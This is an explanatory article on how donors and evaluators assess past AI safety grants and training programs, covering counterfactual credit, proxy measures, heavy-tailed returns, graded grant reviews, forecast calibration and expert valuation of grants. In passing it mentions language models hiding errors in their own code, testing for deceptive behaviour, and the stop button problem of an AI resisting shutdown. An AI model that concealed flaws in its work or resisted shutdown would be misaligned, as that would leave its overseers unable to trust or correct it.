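# Retrospective evaluations of AI safety grants, training programs and field-building

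## What is evaluated, by whom, and what the terms mean

A retrospective evaluation is an assessment of what a grant or program achieved, made after the money has been paid out. AI safety is the field that tries to keep advanced AI systems from causing large-scale harm. Donors fund both research and field-building, which adds people, skills or institutions to the field instead of doing research directly. Some funders call this capacity-building. Evaluators have reviewed old grants, tracked where alumni of training programs went to work, estimated what each extra researcher cost, and surveyed people about what brought them into the field. Many evaluators were assessing their own programs or grants.

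### Who pays

Much of the money comes from Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until 18 November 2025. Its main backer is Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, and it has funded AI safety since 2015 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). It directed over $1 billion in 2025 across all its causes, which range from malaria to farm animals, according to Berger's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026).

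Its capacity-building team gave away over $150 million of that. Asya Bergal, who works on the team, says it has 11 staff, about a third of the organization's AI grantmakers. Each therefore handles more than $13 million per year on average, which presumably leaves little time to review any one grant afterward. Bergal justifies the spending with a multiplier argument, that someone who brings one equally talented friend into the field for a whole career has nearly doubled their own lifetime contribution. This holds only if programs change people's careers, and Bergal's team has surveyed people in the field to find out whether they do.

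The Long-Term Future Fund made smaller grants, many of them to individuals. From 2017 it made more than 820, totaling just under $35 million, an average of under $43,000 each. It closed in August 2026. In *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund*, its head, Caleb Parikh, wrote that it was closing because other funders now make many grants of this sort, its part-time managers had other work they thought more valuable, and grants to individuals or for-profits were legally awkward for the Centre for Effective Altruism, the charity that housed the fund. About $2.8 million of the remaining balance goes to existing applicants and similar projects, and about $0.9 million to a successor.

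EA Funds, the fund's parent organization, opened the successor, the Transformative AI Fund, the same month with a full-time team and roughly $1 million. Its grants will typically be below $150,000, and the team has promised to publish quarterly reports that include impact assessments.

Parikh chose not to hand over the old name because he thinks the fund's track record mostly reflects the judgement of particular people. This matters for anyone using an old evaluation to decide on a new donation. Giving What We Can assessed the Long-Term Future Fund in 2023 and decided to rely on the fund, but its *Effective Altruism Funds* does not extend that conclusion to the new fund, which has new managers and a somewhat different remit.

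### What the programs do

Five organizations come up again and again in the evaluations.

- MATS pairs fellows with mentors from places such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Redwood Research for about twelve weeks of research or field-building. Its summer 2027 fellows get a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 of computing time and free housing.
- BlueDot Impact teaches free online courses in AI safety, AI governance and biosecurity. Over 10,000 people have taken one, according to BlueDot Impact's *About us*.
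- ARENA is a four-to-five-week machine-learning bootcamp in London for around 30 people at a time. It covers travel, food and housing but pays no stipend.
- AI Safety Camp (2025) runs online for three months, with participants working in teams on projects that the organizers selected beforehand.
- Kairos (2026) supports university groups, holds workshops and operates SPAR, a part-time remote program in which aspiring researchers spend 5 to 20 hours a week on a mentor's project. Kairos has $50 million from Coefficient Giving for two years, and expected to take well over 500 people into SPAR's latest round.

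"Alumnus" can mean very different things. One alumnus may have taken a free online course in the evenings, while another may have spent twelve weeks working with a senior researcher after a multi-stage selection process. If 20% of the first group and 75% of the second end up in AI safety jobs, nobody can tell from those figures which program had more effect, because the second group was already much closer to such a job when admitted.

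The programs do most of the evaluating themselves. Laura Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist, audited what 17 programs publish about their results in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (2026). Thomas-Walters, who has no stake in any of the 17, found only one, AI Safety Camp, that had commissioned an outside assessment and published it in full. Funders also evaluate programs, though often in private. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, replied to the audit that Coefficient Giving had carried out several detailed investigations of MATS and never shared them publicly.

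Kidd wants the field to have an independent evaluator, and would fund one if the conflict of interest were not so obvious. He doubts that general evaluation skills would be enough, because judging safety research takes detailed knowledge of it. Another commenter replied that knowing what is good for AI safety is a separate skill from measuring a program's effect, and that few people in the field have trained in measurement. Both points seem right, and they explain some of the unevenness in the published work.

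### From a stipend to lower risk

Hanna, an invented grantee, has a physics degree and works at an insurance company. A program pays her $6,400 a month, the rate at MATS, for three months and finds her a mentor. She writes a paper on how to catch a language model that hides errors in its own code. Seven months later, the safety team at an AI company hires her. Two years after that, the company adopts a check she built, which keeps a dangerous model out of use and makes a catastrophe slightly less likely.

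The paper is an output, something the grant produced. The job is an outcome, a change that came about as a result. The lower chance of catastrophe is the impact, and it is the only part of the story that the funder wanted for its own sake. Each earlier step can fail to lead to the next. Nobody may read the paper, Hanna's team may spend its time making the company's product more reliable and easier to sell, or the check may never be run on a dangerous model.

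A proxy is something measurable that stands in for impact. MATS reports that 75% of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency and security, and that its people have produced more than 215 publications with over 17,000 citations. Kairos counts around 80 people who took full-time jobs at core AI safety organizations after its programs. In Hanna's terms, publications and citations are evidence about the paper, and placement figures are evidence about the job. Both are proxies, but the job is the better one because it is one step closer to impact.

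The counterfactual is what would have happened without the grant or program. Suppose Hanna had already been applying for safety jobs and would have got the same job ten months later without the program. Then the program added ten months of her work to the field. If she stays in the field for twenty years, an evaluator who credits the program with her whole career overstates its effect by a factor of 24. Ten extra months may still justify the program's cost. Kidd says that the main goal of MATS is to get people into the field sooner, and that being the sole cause of their getting hired is secondary.

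The employer's side also has a counterfactual, which people forget more easily. Had Hanna not applied, the company would probably have hired somebody else. If the runner-up was nearly as good, the safety team gained little from her, even if the program changed her life. Thomas-Walters therefore counts a placement as growth of the field only if the person would not have got there anyway and the employer could not have filled the job equally well. None of the 17 programs in the audit had published a comparison group, which would help assess the first condition, or anything on the second.

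In real careers, several sources of support can share credit for the same outcome. Marius Hobbhahn received a book about superintelligence in his first week at university in 2015 and began safety research on the side in 2022 with a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund. He went through MATS in 2023 and then founded Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Hobbhahn has said that Apollo would not exist without MATS, and it might not exist without the earlier grant either. Both counterfactual claims can be true, but an evaluator who gives the fund and MATS full credit for Apollo and then adds up the two has counted one organization twice.

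### Why every evaluation stops at a proxy

Evaluators have no direct measure of the risk of an AI catastrophe, whereas in some other areas of philanthropy they can measure the final goal or something very close to it. For example, Coefficient Giving also funds work against lead poisoning, and cites Bangladesh, where a 2019 study found lead in turmeric, the food safety authority acted, and a follow-up study found that blood lead levels had fallen by roughly 30%.

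Part of the obstacle is arithmetic. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe was 5% and Hanna's work reduced it to 4.999%. The probability of no catastrophe was then 95.001% with her work and 95% without it, a ratio of about 1.00001, so an observer who sees no catastrophe learns essentially nothing about Hanna's effect. Waiting longer or collecting better data on Hanna does not help, because measuring her effect this way would require a large number of other worlds to compare with this one.

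Coefficient Giving accepts this for causes whose final goals are too hard to measure. It gives the example of catastrophic bioterrorism, where it finds formal cost-effectiveness analysis of individual grants less useful and relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking grants against each other. Kidd similarly says that in AI safety the reduction in risk cannot be observed in the near term, and that near-term proxies "might be highly misleading".

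A proxy can mislead evaluators about whether work reduced or increased risk, as well as by how much. Kidd's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains models on people's ratings of their answers. Researchers seriously disagree about whether it has made AI safer or has mainly made it more useful and so hastened its development. A heavily cited paper on the method would score well on any count of citations, but someone who holds the second view would think it did harm. A commenter on Kairos's announcement raised the same worry about training programs, since some people who train for safety work may end up helping AI companies move faster. Counting papers or jobs can't settle this. Someone has to argue for the link between the proxy and the risk, and readers who reject that argument will reasonably reject the evaluation, even if the counting was careful.

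### Means, medians and heavy tails

A hypothetical fund makes ten grants of $40,000 each, and an evaluator with perfect knowledge scores their value as 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 7 and 180. The mean is 20, which is the total of 200 divided by the ten grants. The median, the middle value when the grants are ranked, is 2, a tenth of the mean. One grant accounts for 90% of the total value. A distribution like this, in which a few cases hold much of the total and the mean is far above the median, is called heavy-tailed.

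Many people in the field expect a small share of grants or participants to produce most of the results. EA Funds tells donors to the Transformative AI Fund that most grants will return little or nothing and that an occasional "home run" will make up for them. Kairos assumes "heavy-tailed returns to talent" and judges how fast SPAR works by looking at roughly the top tenth of participants. These are working assumptions, and how far anyone has measured this pattern is a separate question.

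If the assumption holds, ordinary evaluation methods become unreliable. An evaluator with time to study only three of the ten grants, picked at random, will miss the big one 70% of the time and report a mean below 5. The other 30% of the time, the sample will include the big grant and the reported mean will be at least 60. No sample of three gives a mean close to the true 20. A survey that half the grantees ignore has a similar weakness, because its result depends heavily on whether one particular person replied.

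When one grant accounts for most of a fund's value, it also matters more whether that grant would have been funded anyway. If another donor would have paid for the 180-point grant, the fund's own contribution falls from 200 to 20, and correct judgements about the other nine grants make little difference. Thomas-Walters suspects that this is common with people, since the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to enter the field without help. But an organizer at ML4Good, which runs AI safety bootcamps, says that its top three participants often achieve more than the other twelve combined, and that they are the ones the program most wants to speed up. Both views can be right, because a program can have little effect on whether its best people enter the field and still do a lot of good by getting them there a year sooner.

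### The questions, in order

An evaluator of Hanna's grant has five questions to answer.

1. What happened? Somebody has to find the paper and the job, and has to look just as hard for the grantees who never reply to emails.
2. What would have happened anyway? In the example, the same job ten months later.
3. What was the difference worth? This is a judgement about ten months of Hanna's work compared with ten months of the runner-up's, and two experts may put very different values on it.
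4. What did it cost? At the summer 2027 rates for MATS, the stipend and computing time come to $43,200. Housing, meals and staff are extra, and so are the hours of mentors, whom MATS does not pay.
5. How sure can one be? The answer has to carry the doubt from all the earlier steps, and in a heavy-tailed portfolio much of that doubt may sit in one grant.

The order matters most for the second and third questions. An evaluator who values Hanna's work before asking what would have happened without the program will value a twenty-year career, even though the program supplied ten months of it.

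## Grading a fund's past grants against what was expected

An evaluator can assess a whole fund's grants by comparing the reasons the fund gave for each one with what the grantee went on to do. The evaluator decides which grants to include, waits long enough for results to appear, recovers what the fund expected, searches for the results, grades them, and reports what remains unknown. Nuño Sempere did this for two early rounds of the Long-Term Future Fund in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (2021), and was surprised that neither the fund nor a large donor had already done it.

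### From a list of grants to a list of grades

Fixing the sample in advance keeps an evaluator from choosing the grants that people happen to remember. Sempere's sample was the 28 grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds. The fund had recently come under new managers, who made more grants than their predecessors, took more risks and explained their reasons at greater length. Some grants had little to do with AI, such as one for a community hub in Moscow. Sempere excluded five grants, worth $195,000, because of perceived conflicts of interest. Such exclusions are hard to avoid because most people able to judge these grants know some of the grantees, but there is no reason to assume that the five were typical.

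By the time of the review, every grantee had had at least two years to produce something. An earlier review would have counted half-written papers as failures. The drawback of waiting is that a fund keeps changing. Readers told Sempere that by 2021 the fund was already quite different from when it made these grants, so it is unclear how far the results apply to later grants.

Sempere inferred what the fund expected from its published reasoning, such as *Long-Term Future Fund: April 2019 grant recommendations*. Sempere did not have the applications and found some of the reasoning opaque, so the expectations are partly a reconstruction. When a reader asked whose expectations the grades referred to, Sempere said the grades depended on whether the grantee had achieved the purpose in the fund's rationale, or something similarly valuable if plans had changed.

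The search for results was brief and used Google and two discussion sites popular in the field, LessWrong and the EA Forum. Sempere wanted to get most of the value of a full evaluation in a fraction of the time, and published two of the resulting assessments as examples.

Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment, got $39,000. His videos averaged about 20,000 views at the time of the grant, and the nine he made in the next two years averaged 107,000, for a total of 963,000. If the fund paid $39,000 in each of those years, a view cost about 8 cents (Sempere makes it 7). Miles also earned about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, so the fund deserves only part of the credit, but Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap. Sempere graded the grant "more successful than expected", but adds that the most important effects would be producing researchers or donors,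 or changing society more broadly, and that these are still uncertain and hard to measure.

Vyacheslav Matyuhin got $50,000 for Kocherga, the hub in Moscow. Its website is in Russian, and Sempere relied largely on Matyuhin's own account. By that account, the grant kept the hub open until 2020, after which it covered its own costs and moved online, with 8 to 12 events a week. Sempere thought the case for its impact was about as good as three years earlier, and graded the grant "as successful as expected". The other published grade is based on public view counts.

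### What six silent grants do to the result

Of the 23 grants that Sempere assessed, worth $803,650, six did better than expected, five did as expected, three fell short of the fund's hopes, three failed, and six had too little information to grade. If success means doing at least as well as expected, the success rate depends heavily on what one assumes about the six ungraded grants.

| Assumption about the six unknowns | Successes, by number of grants | Successes, by dollars |
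|---|---|---|
| All failed | 11 of 23 (48%) | 41% |
| Left out of the count | 11 of 17 (65%) | 63% |
| All succeeded | 17 of 23 (74%) | 76% |

The range is wider in dollars because the unknown grants were larger, about $48,000 on average against $30,000 for the rest.

Sempere also mentions "a 30 to 40% success rate", which is lower than anything in the table, and does not explain it. He may have included the five excluded grants in the total, since eleven successes out of 28 grants is 39%, and the share by dollars is 33%. If so, eleven grants count as failures only because nobody graded them, and people should not quote the figure as the fund's success rate. With all eleven ungraded grants treated as unknown, the rate is between 39% and 79%.

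Excluding the unknown grants gives the right success rate only if successful and failed projects are equally likely to leave no trace. Sempere argued in a later discussion that failures are more likely to leave none, because people write up their successes but not their failures. If failures were three times as likely as successes to leave no trace, then given the 11 visible successes and 6 visible failures, about 1.8 of the six unknown grants would have succeeded, and the overall success rate would be about 55%.

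Another participant in that discussion objected that an evaluator who finds nothing should report only that it is unclear what happened, since the grantee may have fallen ill or taken a better job. This seems right for a named person but not for a whole round, where many grants with no visible results are evidence of disappointing outcomes. However, when Sempere followed up on some of these grants, some turned out to have produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. Writing to all six grantees would probably have narrowed the range more than any modelling of what missing results imply.

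The same problem affects Sempere's finding that grantees who had already done the kind of work they applied for did significantly better. The finding fits a model in which people first show their ability through unpaid work and then get paid for it. But experienced people also tend to have a larger presence online, so a quick web search will find more of what they produce, which may account for some of the difference.

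### What "as expected" leaves out

A grade of "as expected" doesn't show how much a grant was worth. If the managers of the hypothetical ten-grant fund had hoped for 300 points from its 180-point grant, an evaluator would mark that grant "not as successful as hoped for", while a grant worth 2 points would get the top grade if they had expected 1. A reader of Sempere's review noticed that its results were consistent with a single grant, possibly one of the disappointing ones, producing 99% of the impact. Sempere agreed that not measuring total value was a weakness.

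This is also why readers disagreed about whether the fund had done well. Sempere found the success rate intuitively disappointing but thought it might show that the fund was taking the right amount of risk. One commenter thought the opposite, that so many successes meant the fund was playing it too safe. Another noted that the graded grants split almost evenly, with six above expectations, five in line and six below, and concluded that the fund had known roughly what to expect. That reading is closest to what the grades measure, although it relies on Sempere's reconstruction of the expectations and leaves out the unknowns. Whether the fund took enough risk depends on how much the best grants were worth, which some evaluators have asked experts to estimate.

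### Why the full version stayed private

Sempere wrote an assessment of each grant but shared the full document only with some of the fund's managers, a few of whom found it at least somewhat useful. Sempere thought that a public verdict could hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk and failed, and that the assessments were speculative enough that some might be wrong. Of the two published examples, one was about a fairly public figure and the other was about a private individual whom Sempere had asked for permission. Both grants were successes, so readers haven't seen a failing grade or how much evidence one required.

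In the discussion that followed, one person suggested letting each grantee veto publication. If a grantee did so, the evaluator would reveal only whether the verdict was positive or negative. Another worried that public reviews would deter people from applying with speculative projects, which this fund existed to support. A third said that a harsh assessment is easier to bear when it is one of twenty than when it appears alone.

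In 2024 a critic went through the fund's public database and wrote a forum post assessing one grant, $100,000 that the fund had given a games company in July 2022. The money was for a video game about the stop button problem, the difficulty of building an AI that does not resist being switched off. Nearly two years later the critic could find no sign of the game. The critic wrote that many other grants were as bad or worse but did not list them, so readers can't tell from the post how common such failures were.

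The manager who had evaluated the grant conceded that it looked bad in retrospect and that they would probably not make it again, but argued in its defence that most early-stage ventures produce nothing, and that in mid-2022 money was abundant and good projects were scarce. Two of the fund's managers also disagreed about what a finished game would have achieved. They discussed a popular game about an AI that makes paperclips, which reached more than 450,000 players in its first 11 days. One knew of no lasting effect on AI safety, while the other knew several people who had discovered ideas about safety through it and guessed that this alone was worth more than $100,000. Their disagreement about a famous game suggests that an obscure one would probably have been hard to grade too.

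### The retrospective work that did not appear

In reply to the critic, the Long-Term Future Fund agreed that it should evaluate more of its old grants in public. It said it had commissioned some retrospective work, was unhappy with the results, and was looking for a better approach, but it did not explain what had gone wrong. The fund had earlier said it was trying to work with outside groups and expected to publish something eventually, particularly on grants that pay people to learn new skills. It appears to have published no such review before it closed, and its closing announcement does not mention one.

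The fund's grantees sent in progress reports every six months, but the fund lacked the staff time to work with them. Asya Bergal's *Reflections on my time on the Long-Term Future Fund* (2023) reports that managers generally gave the fund 3 to 10 hours a week, while the number of grants rose from 34 in 2020 to 263 in the year to March 2023. As chair, Bergal stopped requiring detailed public write-ups and allowed some grants to stay out of the public record. Bergal still thinks this was a good tradeoff because it let the fund make more good grants.

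Anyone repeating Sempere's review on the later rounds would have an incomplete list of grants and, for many of them, no published reasoning to compare with the results.

Bergal also names some grants that look "great" in hindsight, including those to Robert Miles and MATS (then called SERI MATS). A list of successes chosen by the person who ran the fund can't show how often its grants succeeded. But when a few grants produce most of a portfolio's value, a short list of the biggest successes may be more informative about total value than a success rate, provided someone independent checks whether those projects would have found money elsewhere.

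### Scoring the forecasts in grant documents

Sempere had to guess at the fund's expectations because nobody had recorded them in a checkable form. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, includes an optional section for predictions in its internal grant write-ups. Each prediction has a probability and a date, such as a 70% chance that the grantee will have staff in two more European countries by January 2018. Staff later mark each prediction true or false. Prieto (2022) analysed the results in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*

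By March 2022 the staff had made 2,850 predictions and scored 743 of them as true or false. Prieto does not say how many concerned AI, and the examples range from vaccine trials to the welfare of hens, so the results cover the whole organization and may not hold for its AI grants.

Forecasters are well calibrated if the things they call 70% likely happen about 70% of the time. The percentages below come from Prieto's counts. A forecast of exactly 70% belongs in the 60–70% row.

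| Stated probability | Forecasts scored | Came true |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 44 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 42 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 73 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 60 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 151 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 100 | 64% |
| 60–70% | 130 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 94 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 41 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 8 | 63% |

Prieto concludes that the organization was reasonably well calibrated except above 90%, where it was overconfident. That exception is based on eight forecasts, five of which came true. A reader pointed out smaller signs of overconfidence at both ends of the scale, and Prieto agreed that the overall pattern was evidence of overconfidence.

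Calibration is only part of forecasting well. If half of all predictions come true, someone who answers 50% every time is perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts don't help a fund choose between grants. The Brier score rewards both calibration and the ability to tell successes from failures. It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the prediction comes true and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it comes true and 0.49 if it doesn't, while answering 50% every time scores 0.25.

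Open Philanthropy's forecasts had a Brier score of 0.217. In slides for a workshop, *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?* (2022), Prieto splits this into 0.004 for miscalibration, minus 0.037 for resolution, plus 0.250 for the uncertainty of the events themselves. Resolution measures how well the forecasts separated events that happened from those that did not. Because half of the predictions came true, it could have been as high as 0.25. The staff therefore had a good sense of how uncertain they were but only a modest ability to predict which milestones a grantee would reach. Prieto notes that they made most forecasts in seconds or minutes, and doubts whether spending much longer would be worth it.

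Many outcomes are unknown here as well. Of the 1,345 predictions ready for scoring, 602 (45%) had no true-or-false score, compared with the 26% of grants that Sempere could not grade. Many of the 602 were waiting for a decision on renewing the grant, so Prieto warns against treating them as a random sample. The person who made a prediction also usually scored it, and could easily choose easy questions or read an ambiguous result generously, even without meaning to. Prieto's slides list this as a serious worry.

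Forecasts fix one fault of Sempere's method. If a manager gives a project a 10% chance of success and it fails, the failure counts mildly in favour of the manager's judgement, whereas a grader with no stated odds may call it a bad grant. But averaging gives a forecast about hiring two postdocs the same weight as one about a breakthrough. Prieto similarly argues that good foresight does not guarantee good decisions, because an event's probability is unrelated to its importance. A fund could predict nine small grants perfectly, miss the 180-point one, and still get an excellent score.

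GiveWell, which recommends mainly global health charities, reviewed its own grant forecasts and found them slightly too optimistic. It considered it more important that a forecast is useful for evaluation only if someone will know the outcome when the forecast comes due. Some of its forecasts were about the results of analyses it planned to do later, and it had not done those analyses by the due date.

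### Judging the process instead

An evaluator can also judge whether a fund's way of choosing grants is likely to produce good ones, without looking at the results. Giving What We Can did this to decide which funds to recommend to donors. According to *Our 2023 evaluations of evaluators* (2023), its researchers asked each organization for information, worked out which questions would decide the recommendation, showed the organization those questions, and then investigated until they felt able to justify a decision. They spent about 10 researcher-days on each organization on average, much of it on planning and communication.

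Giving What We Can found that the Long-Term Future Fund had high-quality applicants, a good basic process for choosing among them, and room to use more money. But the fund needed to record its reasoning more often and better, and to answer applicants faster. Bergal's figures support the criticism about speed, with a median response time of 29 days between January 2022 and April 2023 and a mean of 54 days over the fund's history. Giving What We Can still recommended the fund, partly because it knew of no clearly better option for reducing catastrophic risks. It found no good reason to prefer either this fund or Longview's Longtermism Fund, so it planned to split its own fund for this area equally between the two.

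This kind of evaluation can use evidence that outsiders never see. For the companion report, *Evaluation report — Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund*, Townsend (2023) had access to internal documents and the reasoning behind a selection of grants. Such an evaluation is also more up to date, because it examines the people and procedures that will handle the next donation, whereas Sempere graded decisions made two or three years earlier.

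The weakness of a process review is that a sensible process can still pick projects that achieve nothing. "No clearly better option" only compares a fund with other funds, and it would hold even if all of them were achieving little. Process reviews and outcome reviews also depend on the same records, so the lack of recorded reasoning that Giving What We Can found would also make those grants harder to grade later.

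### Reviews since 2025

No AI safety funder appears to have published a graded review of its past grants in 2025 or 2026, and Coefficient Giving keeps its detailed investigations private. Longview's *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* describes the fund's annual report for 2025 as an overview of the fund and the grants it made from $1.5 million in donations. That sounds more like an account of where the money went than an assessment of results.

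The closest recent example comes from ACX Grants, a small-grants program run by the blogger Scott Alexander that covers many fields. In *ACX Grants Project Updates*, grantees rated themselves after one year on a scale from 1 to 10, where 5 meant "about as well as expected". Self-rating takes little effort and draws on the people who know the most about each project, but they also have the most reason to rate it favorably. Some grantees also stop responding. One grantee, working to find the targets of new antibiotics, reported 8 out of 10 after a year but had sent no update when Alexander published *ACX Grants 1-3 Year Updates* (2025). Many others had not replied either, and many said that the request had gone to their spam folder.

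Process reviews have also become harder to arrange. Giving What We Can approached eight potential evaluators and grantmakers working on catastrophic risks, but only one, a Longview fund for nuclear weapons policy, was available and ready for evaluation, according to *Our plans for the Risks and Resilience Fund* (2026). The Transformative AI Fund has agreed to an evaluation in early 2027, once it has a record to examine. Its first quarterly report is due before the end of 2026, and in *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* its team asks donors to judge the fund by its quarterly reports once they are out.

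## Asking experts how much past grants were worth

Grades show whether a grant met expectations, but not how much more it was worth than another grant. To estimate that, an evaluator can ask experts in the field to compare the grants with each other. In *An experiment eliciting relative estimates for Open Philanthropy’s 2018 AI safety grants* (Sempere, 2022), six researchers estimated the value of the nine grants above $10,000 that Open Philanthropy made in 2018 to reduce risks from AI.

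| Grant | Amount |
|---|---|
| UC Berkeley, AI safety research | $1,145,000 |
| Open Phil AI Fellowship, 2018 class | $1,135,000 |
| Ought, general support | $525,000 |
| University of Oxford, research on the global politics of AI (GovAI) | $429,770 |
| Wilson Center, AI policy seminars | $400,000 |
| Scholarships for Michael Cohen and Dmitrii Krasheninnikov | about $159,000 |
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute, retraining program | $150,000 |
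| AI Impacts, general support | $100,000 |
| Stanford University, machine-learning security | $100,000 |

The scholarship figure comes from LongtermWiki's *AI Scholarships*, and the total is about $4.1 million.

Sempere chose friends and colleagues whose judgement he trusted and who already knew something about the grants, since learning about them from scratch would have taken too long. He asked them to estimate each grant's counterfactual value in hindsight, so an excellent project that would have found the money elsewhere could be rated as worth little. The raters mostly gave ranges for the ratio between two grants' values. An answer of "1 to 10" meant the rater was 90% sure the ratio lay between those numbers.

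### Turning ratios into a scale

Suppose a rater says that grant A was worth 4 times as much as grant B, and B 5 times as much as grant C. If C counts as 1, then B is 5 and A is 20. The total is 26, so A has 77% of the value, B has 19% and C has 4%.

Now the rater compares A with C directly and says A was worth 8 times as much, not 20. Nothing in the answers shows which one is wrong. For an earlier experiment, *Valuing research works by eliciting comparisons from EA researchers* (Sempere, 2022) took the geometric mean of the values given by the different routes between two items, which here makes A worth √(20 × 8), or about 12.6, times as much as C. But that makes A only about 2.5 times as valuable as B, when the rater said 4.

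*Estimating value from pairwise comparisons* (Moss 2022) resolves the contradiction by adjusting all the answers. It takes logarithms to turn the ratios into differences, then uses linear regression to find the values that best fit all the differences. In the example, this divides the first two ratios by about 1.36 and multiplies the third by the same factor, which gives values of 10.9 for A, 3.7 for B and 1 for C.

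Real contradictions can be much larger. In Sempere's earlier experiment, six researchers compared 15 pieces of writing, ranging from a forum comment to Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. One chain of Misha Yagudin's answers implied that one piece was 400 times as valuable as another, but Yagudin's direct answer was 33 times. Gavin Leech's answers gave a ratio of 10 by one route and 50,000 by another.

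Four of the six, including Yagudin and Leech, also took part in the grants experiment. In that experiment, one participant's central estimates were that AI Impacts was about 109 times as valuable as Ought, and GovAI about 40 times as valuable as AI Impacts. Together, these imply that GovAI was about 4,300 times as valuable as Ought, but when the same participant compared the two directly, the answer was about 400 times.

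Moss reanalysed the data on the 15 pieces and found that, for five of the six raters, a typical answer differed from the values that best fit that rater's answers by a factor of 2.4 to 2.8. For Leech, the factor was about 9, or 2.4 after dropping four extreme comparisons. Leech had tried hard to be consistent. Moss advises against this because it makes answers look more precise than they are, and because raters who remember their earlier answers let the order of the questions affect later ones.

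Moss was impressed by how well the six raters agreed, with a score of 0.70 where 1 is perfect agreement. But the average rater thought the best piece was worth about 40 million times as much as the worst, and differences that large make it easier to agree, as when comparing Shannon's paper with a forum comment. A list of grants to AI safety organizations probably has fewer comparisons this easy.

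### The five steps

The grants experiment took each participant about two to three hours.

1. They read Sempere's briefing on the grants and the instructions (10 to 30 minutes).
2. They estimated the value of the grants in two ways, first with an app that asked for pairwise comparisons and then with a tree of estimates (20 to 40 minutes).
3. They looked at both results and gave a best guess (5 to 30 minutes).
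4. They discussed the grants as a group for an hour, about a month later.
5. They divided about 100 points among the nine grants (5 to 30 minutes).

In the tree, a rater compares each grant with a reference grant of the same kind, then compares the reference grants with one common unit. Sempere's unit was a year of work by Paul Christiano, a well-known alignment researcher. Ratings in this unit can be converted into progress on the final goal, reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or something similarly bad). One participant guessed that a Christiano-year reduced this risk by 0.03%, in which case a grant worth a tenth of a Christiano-year would have reduced it by 0.003%.

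Not everyone did every step. One participant used only the app before joining the discussion, and another missed the discussion and read the notes.

### One person, two answers

Five participants used both methods on all nine grants, which gives 45 pairs of ranges. In 19 of the pairs (42%), the two ranges did not overlap. One participant had six non-overlapping pairs out of nine, and another had only one.

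Sempere's summary that the estimates "did not tend to overlap" is a little too strong, since 26 pairs did. But when two ranges for the same quantity don't overlap, at least one must miss the true value. So at least 19 of the 90 ranges (21%) were wrong, while well-calibrated 90% ranges should miss only about 10% of the time. The real figure is probably higher, because two overlapping ranges can both be wrong.

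Sempere also thought the ranges were too narrow. He suspects that some participants were estimating a grant's expected value, an average over the ways things might have gone, rather than what it actually achieved. A person can know the first fairly precisely while being very unsure of the second. His instructions had not made clear which of the two he wanted.

### Most of the value on one grant

Many participants gave most of the value to a single grant. Before the discussion, one person's best guess gave GovAI 71 points out of 100, 3.3 times the 21.2 points for the next-highest grant, the two scholarships. Participants widely saw some of the other grants as close to worthless, and they disagreed about how much harm a grant could have done. These are the participants' beliefs, and the true spread in value may be different.

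The points measure total value, so an evaluator still has to divide them by the cost. GovAI's grant cost 2.7 times as much as the scholarships, so by this person's estimates it was only about 1.2 times as good per dollar. That difference would matter much less to someone deciding what to fund next than the gap between these two grants and the other seven, which received 86% of the money and less than 8% of the points.

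### Did the discussion bring them closer to the truth?

Sempere points out that the six participants' ranges for GovAI all overlapped after the discussion, but they did so only between 48 and 54. The widest range, 0.1 to 1,000, would overlap with almost anything. Another ran from −16 to 54, which allows for GovAI having done harm, and another from 48 to 90, which gives it about half of all the value or more. The other three started between 20 and 41 and ended between 124 and 233. A reader also noticed an error in the data, where one participant's range for the fellowship, 250 to 320, did not contain that participant's own median of 35.

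Sempere treats the convergence as weak evidence of accuracy. He mentions Aumann's agreement theorem, which implies that rational people who start from the same assumptions and know each other's opinions should agree. The converse isn't true, though, because people can also agree for bad reasons.

The briefing would be a bad reason for the estimates to converge, but it can't easily explain why they did so after the discussion, since participants had it before their first estimates. Some participants complained that it contained Sempere's opinions, while others found the opinions useful. Sempere was not very worried, because he thought being anchored on something accurate did little damage. A reader replied that of course Sempere thought the anchor was accurate, as the opinions were his own, and I agree.

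Deference is harder to rule out. In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds* (Navajas, Armand and colleagues, 2022), 650 students without significant art training guessed the prices of eight paintings. Groups of five then discussed four of the paintings for two minutes each to try to agree on a price, and afterwards everyone guessed again in private. The guesses within each group moved closer together and people became more confident. The study shows that discussion can have these effects even when nobody has much knowledge to share, though it probably exaggerates them because it left out groups that failed to agree.

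Grant reviewers report something similar. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* (Gallo, Schmaling and colleagues, 2020) surveyed 671 scientists who had recently sat on grant panels. Most found the discussions useful for clarifying differences of opinion, but one respondent described panels that accepted the primary reviewer's assessment at face value and were reluctant to discuss a dissenting view. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions* cites studies in which panel discussion reduced disagreement between reviewers without making the final score more reliable.

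Discussion can still help if people judge for themselves. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process* describes a protocol in which experts investigate a question, discuss it and then give estimates, which an organizer combines. The protocol has helped groups predict which research findings will replicate. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* used the same protocol. To limit peer pressure, it kept scores anonymous in both rounds and did not seek consensus. Unlike a replication forecast, however, an estimate of GovAI's value can't be checked against a later result. The best available check is probably Sempere's suggestion of having a second group estimate the value of the same grants without contact with the first.

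### Averaging when some grants may have done harm

Comparing grants by ratio stops making sense when one of them has negative value. If grant B did harm, then saying that grant A was worth four times as much as B means that A did four times as much harm.

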